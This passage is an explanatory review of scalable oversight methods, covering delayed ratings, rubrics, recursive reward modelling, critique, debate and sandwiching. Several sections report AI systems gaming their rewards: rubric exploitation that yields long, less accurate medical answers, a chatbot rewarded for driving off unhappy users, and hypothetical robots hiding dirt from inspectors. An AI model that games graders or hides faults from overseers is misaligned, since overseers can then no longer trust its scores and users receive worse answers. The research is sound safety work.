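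*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long study of AI companionship. People felt slightly better after talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than after talking to one that avoided it, but the benefit shrank with repeated conversations, and their psychological and social health did not improve. Even a perfect simulation of the first conversation would have captured only the initial improvement in mood.

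### Waiting for the real outcome

A developer can avoid the simulator's errors by asking people what happened. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to offer a version of their chatbots trained for users' long-term well-being. They suggest contacting willing users days or weeks after a conversation and using their answers to evaluate the chatbot at first, then to train it if the answers prove to be valid measures. But real people then bear the consequences of any bad advice before the developer learns about it, which simulation avoids.

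It is also hard to tell which reply changed a delayed rating. Suppose users rate a chatbot once a month, the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and one better reply raises a user's rating by 0.05 points. Detecting that effect reliably would take about 25,000 users with the better reply and 25,000 without it. If a new policy raises the rating by half a point, about 250 users in each group would be enough. Delayed ratings are therefore much better suited to comparing policies than to scoring single replies.

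A model that predicts the final rating during the conversation can help divide credit among the replies. If a reply raises the predicted rating from 5 to 7, it gets 2 points, and if the next reply lowers the prediction to 6, that reply loses 1 point. Anderson and colleagues point out that such rewards can make training easier without changing which policy is best. The developer still needs real final ratings, both to train the predictor and to provide the reward that its predictions supplement.

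Other methods use reactions that users give before they know how things turned out. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats the user's next message as a weak reward, positive for words such as "thanks" and negative for words such as "redo". It reduces the reward when the next message has little to do with the previous exchange, because it is then unclear what the user is reacting to. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also learns from users' follow-up messages, along with their longer conversation history. These reactions come from real people and arrive quickly, but someone may thank a chatbot for advice that later turns out badly.

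Many users will never provide a later rating, and in the BITE study well under half of the conversations received one. Participants in larger studies have to do a lot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recruited 1,400 adults, and those assigned to an AI had to complete 12 conversations over three weeks and regular surveys.

Drop-out is especially harmful in training if the policy causes it. Suppose 100 people use an honest chatbot and 100 use a flattering one.

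| | Honest | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply to the survey | 90 | 70 |
| Their average rating | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Average rating the others would have given | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| True average | 6.35 | 5.8 |

The flattering chatbot gets the higher score because its unhappiest users have left. Training on the survey would reward it for driving them away.

Following up with people also threatens their privacy, because the developer has to link what they told a chatbot to what later happened in their lives. Critics fear this would encourage surveillance. Anderson and colleagues respond that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already optimise for engagement without checking its long-run effects. But voluntary follow-ups leave out everyone who declines. Privacy concerns also limit experiments. Suh and colleagues used only writing tasks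 in their study with people, partly to avoid collecting personal information.

The policy and the users may have changed by the time the ratings arrive, but old data can remain useful. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a simulated user on conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024, and the assistant trained with it did just as well with a simulated user based on conversations that took place in another period with other chatbots. However, *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that people change how much weight they give to different qualities, so developers have to recalibrate automated judges regularly.

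Waiting can make the rating less useful if the AI system itself changes the user's standards, as when a robot's user grows used to a messy office. A developer who decides that the user's original standards should count could instead simulate the office as it will be in six months and show it to a rater who still holds those standards.

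## Making a thorough check cheaper

A developer who has cut the number of expert checks as far as possible can still try to reduce the work in each one. Amodei and colleagues suggested two alternatives to learning from a few scored episodes, both of which use what experts know without asking them to judge every room.

### General rules and delegated rewards

In *distant supervision*, experts give a system facts about the work as a whole, or rough rules that each cover many cases. For example, a linguist might tell it that sentences contain at least one noun on average, instead of labelling the nouns in thousands of sentences.

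Suppose long inspections have found hidden messes in 15% of the rooms that look clean, but the reward model predicts them in only 300 of 10,000 such rooms. The developer can train the model to predict closer to 1,500. The developer still doesn't know which other rooms have a hidden mess, so an expert might add the rule that if the bin is nearly empty after the robot cleans a dusty room, there is probably dirt under the rug. Writing the rule takes minutes, and a program can apply it to every room.

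This saves a lot of expert time, but the developer has to trust that the figure and the rule stay true during training. For example, a robot trained against the bin rule could learn to drop clean paper in the bin.

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* divides the work among several agents. A top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, such as which rooms to clean this week, and is rarely rewarded. It delegates each job to a sub-agent, which it rewards for finishing. Sub-agents can delegate further, down to an agent that steers the vacuum cleaner and gets a reward every few seconds for picking up dirt.

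If each top-level episode covers 50 rooms, 100,000 room cleanings make up only 2,000 episodes. A three-hour inspection after each episode would take 6,000 hours, compared with 300,000 for a three-hour inspection of every room. But the inspector would have less than four minutes per room, so the saving comes partly from looking less closely. The sub-agents' rewards are also proxies, so a sub-agent rewarded for leaving a bare floor can sweep the dirt under the rug. The top-level agent now does most of the supervising instead of the expert, and it has to learn from rare inspections what to ask the sub-agents for.

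### Splitting a long evaluation into parts

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed that AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. In *recursive reward modelling*, a developer first trains an agent on a task that people can judge unaided. That agent then helps people judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on.

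One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Every novel would take too long for people to read, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants by judging their work.

The method assumes that the parts of the evaluation cover everything that matters. If the assistants inspect an office's floors, desks and bins but not its varnish, training gives the robot no reason to protect the varnish. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for omissions. They left open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent.

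In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI split the long task of summarising a novel into smaller ones. They divided novels into short passages and trained GPT-3 to summarise each one, using human-written summaries and human comparisons of the model's attempts. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read it would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

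The summaries were plausible, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context. For about 5% of books, the summary was as good as a human-written one. The input also became increasingly unfamiliar to the model at higher levels, because the model was summarising its own earlier output. More training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level above.

Small errors can add up over several levels. Suppose each summary drops a given important detail 10% of the time, and a long book needs four levels of summary. The detail has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of surviving the first three summaries and reaching the person who judges the last one. That person never sees the other 27% of such details and can't penalise the final summary for omitting them. Errors also add up across parts. If ten assistants each inspect one part of an office and each has a 5% chance of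 missing a fault there, an office with a fault in every part will get a completely correct report only 60% of the time.

Splitting the work did save labour for books, but the people judging the upper levels had to trust the summaries below. They could trace a doubtful statement back to the original passage, but when a summary left something out, they had no statement to trace.

### Criteria that an AI grader can apply

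Another way to save expert time is to have the expert write a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria for a good result, usually with weights. An AI grader then decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The score is normally the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight available. Some criteria have negative weights, for things an answer should avoid.

A rubric saves more expert time the more often the developer can reuse it. One rubric could serve for thousands of storerooms, but a medical question may need its own. Developers can also have a language model write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model drafts them from a reference answer and sorts them into essential points, important points, optional points and common pitfalls. This saves more expert time, but the developer then has to trust the model to choose and rank the criteria as well as to grade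 with them.

The best-known expert-written rubrics belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. The grader had a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 weights the "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, and a perfect score is 1. It is more informative than simple agreement here because physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would match 77% of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

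Physicians disagreed about 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly reduced disagreement, so a few unusually strict doctors were not the cause. Missing context in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Supplying that context might help a little, though its absence explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

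Training on rubrics often works. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes models with 4 to 235 billion parameters that improved on unfamiliar agent tasks after training on expert-written criteria. But a grader that agrees with physicians on ordinary answers may still misjudge answers from a model trained to score well with that grader.

### How models exploit rubrics

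In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader or a strong one, and had three leading models check the grading. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the model had newly earned credit for. With the weak grader on medical questions, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one.

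A better grader did not make up for what the rubric left out. After training with the strong medical grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, perhaps because it is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could go wrong.

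*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, one of which is that the answer tells the patient to go to hospital. An answer that omits this but meets eight other criteria scores 0.8, twice as much as one that includes it and meets three others. The paper proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the credit if the answer does something such as delaying urgent care.

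The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria grouped, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

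When told only that a baby had a fever, the model trained on added criteria wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text. Shortening the model's answers by 42% did not restore their appropriateness.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how a developer combines criteria matters. The rest of the loss may occur because the rubrics omit important faults, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue. The damage also varied by subject. In creative writing, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the model trained on added criteria to the untrained one.

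In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores reflect medical errors by inserting one into an otherwise unchanged answer and scoring both versions. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result was no change in the score. Counting ties as half, the original answer scored higher under HealthBench's rubrics 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one example, an answer recommending a hundred times the safe dose scored the same as the safe version.

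Rubrics were better at catching errors that their writers could anticipate, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait. Wrong doses were among the hardest to catch, because a rubric's writer can't list every number an answer might get wrong. Farrow and colleagues then had an AI system search for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs of answers with tied scores. It flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real errors, but an expert would have to examine them all to find out, which uses up some of the time the rubric saved.

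Several projects try to limit such exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give a grader known biases to see when a policy begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. Experts still have to notice new kinds of fault, add criteria for them and check a random sample of the grader's verdicts. Rubrics therefore save time on routine grading, but part of that time goes into writing and revising criteria.

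### Helping the rater

AI can also help a person make the judgement. In a *critique*, an AI system points out possible faults, so a person reviewing a program can check a particular line instead of searching all of it. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Both methods rely on people finding it easier to check an objection than to think of one.

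*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the results so far as mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT criticised code better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debate has helped only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divided the work differently, using people's verdicts only where an AI rater was unsure. The AI searched the web to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and the majority verdict became its answer, with the size of the majority as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several hired raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the hired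 raters. Using the hired raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This saved people from rating 85% of the sentences, but it relied on the AI's confidence to find the difficult ones. Nobody checked the 1,638 sentences the AI kept, and it was wrong about roughly 125 of them, more than half of all its mistakes.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. Only showing raters the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. This raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was correct, and left it about the same when the verdict was wrong.

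Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than without help. They relied on the AI too much, despite warnings that it could be mistaken. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score had a similar effect. A simple form of debate, with one argument for each verdict, neither helped nor misled raters.

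The combined system reached 91.3% when raters were shown evidence. Part of the gain over the earlier 89.3% may come from practice, since that figure used ratings from a previous round and many of the same people could take part in both. In a later round, raters working alone had improved considerably and the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance helps as raters gain experience.

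### Keeping the experts for the final test

*Sandwiching* tests whether such help works. The developer chooses a task on which an AI model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and experts grade the results only at the end. Anthropic tried this in a 2022 study of scalable oversight, using exam questions and questions about long passages. People who could question an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot on its own or people working without it. In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, a small model takes the participants' place.

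For the robot, office workers with an AI assistant might judge 200 rooms in 20 minutes each. Experts would then inspect the same rooms for three hours each, for a total of 600 hours and $51,600 at Mercor's rate. If the two groups' verdicts matched closely, the developer could use the office workers for the other rooms, and experts would check the method rather than every batch of work.

The developer would have to repeat the test after training the robot on the office workers' verdicts, in case the robot had learned to hide dirt where they and their assistant don't look. Each repeat would take another 600 hours. The office workers would also need over 33,000 hours to check 100,000 rooms at 20 minutes each.

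### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only to rule out answers in their own field. For example, a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's illness may still be sure that it isn't heart disease.

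Their method needs a question with a fixed list of answers and one specialist per answer. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A yes gives the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. To estimate an AI system's accuracy *A* from the noes, let *K* be the number of options and *q* the share of cases in which the AI avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. A wrong answer matches the ruled-out option with probability 1/(*K* − 1), so

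*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

If there are four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Each no gives less information than a full answer, so it takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* noes to match the precision of one full answer, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. That is about 3.9 noes in this example, but 71 for a system with 20% accuracy on questions with 16 options.

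The experiments fit this pattern. On medical abstracts with a handful of disease categories, noes gave an estimate of 69%, close to the 70% from full answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, noes gave 11% and full answers gave 19%, and the typical error of the estimate from noes was 16 points. Combining noes with some full answers gave steadier estimates than either alone. Yin and colleagues also used scores based on noes to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising language models. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three sets of questions.

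However, no specialists took part. The researchers generated every "no" from answers they already had, so none was wrong. Real specialists make mistakes, and their fields overlap. An illness could also fall outside everyone's field, or the question might have no fixed list of answers, such as when a user judges an office.

The method saves expert time only if ruling out an option is much quicker than finding the answer. In the example with four options, ruling one out would have to take less than about a quarter as long as a full diagnosis. If nobody can make the full diagnosis, the method saves no expert time, but it lets specialists help evaluate the system when they otherwise couldn't.
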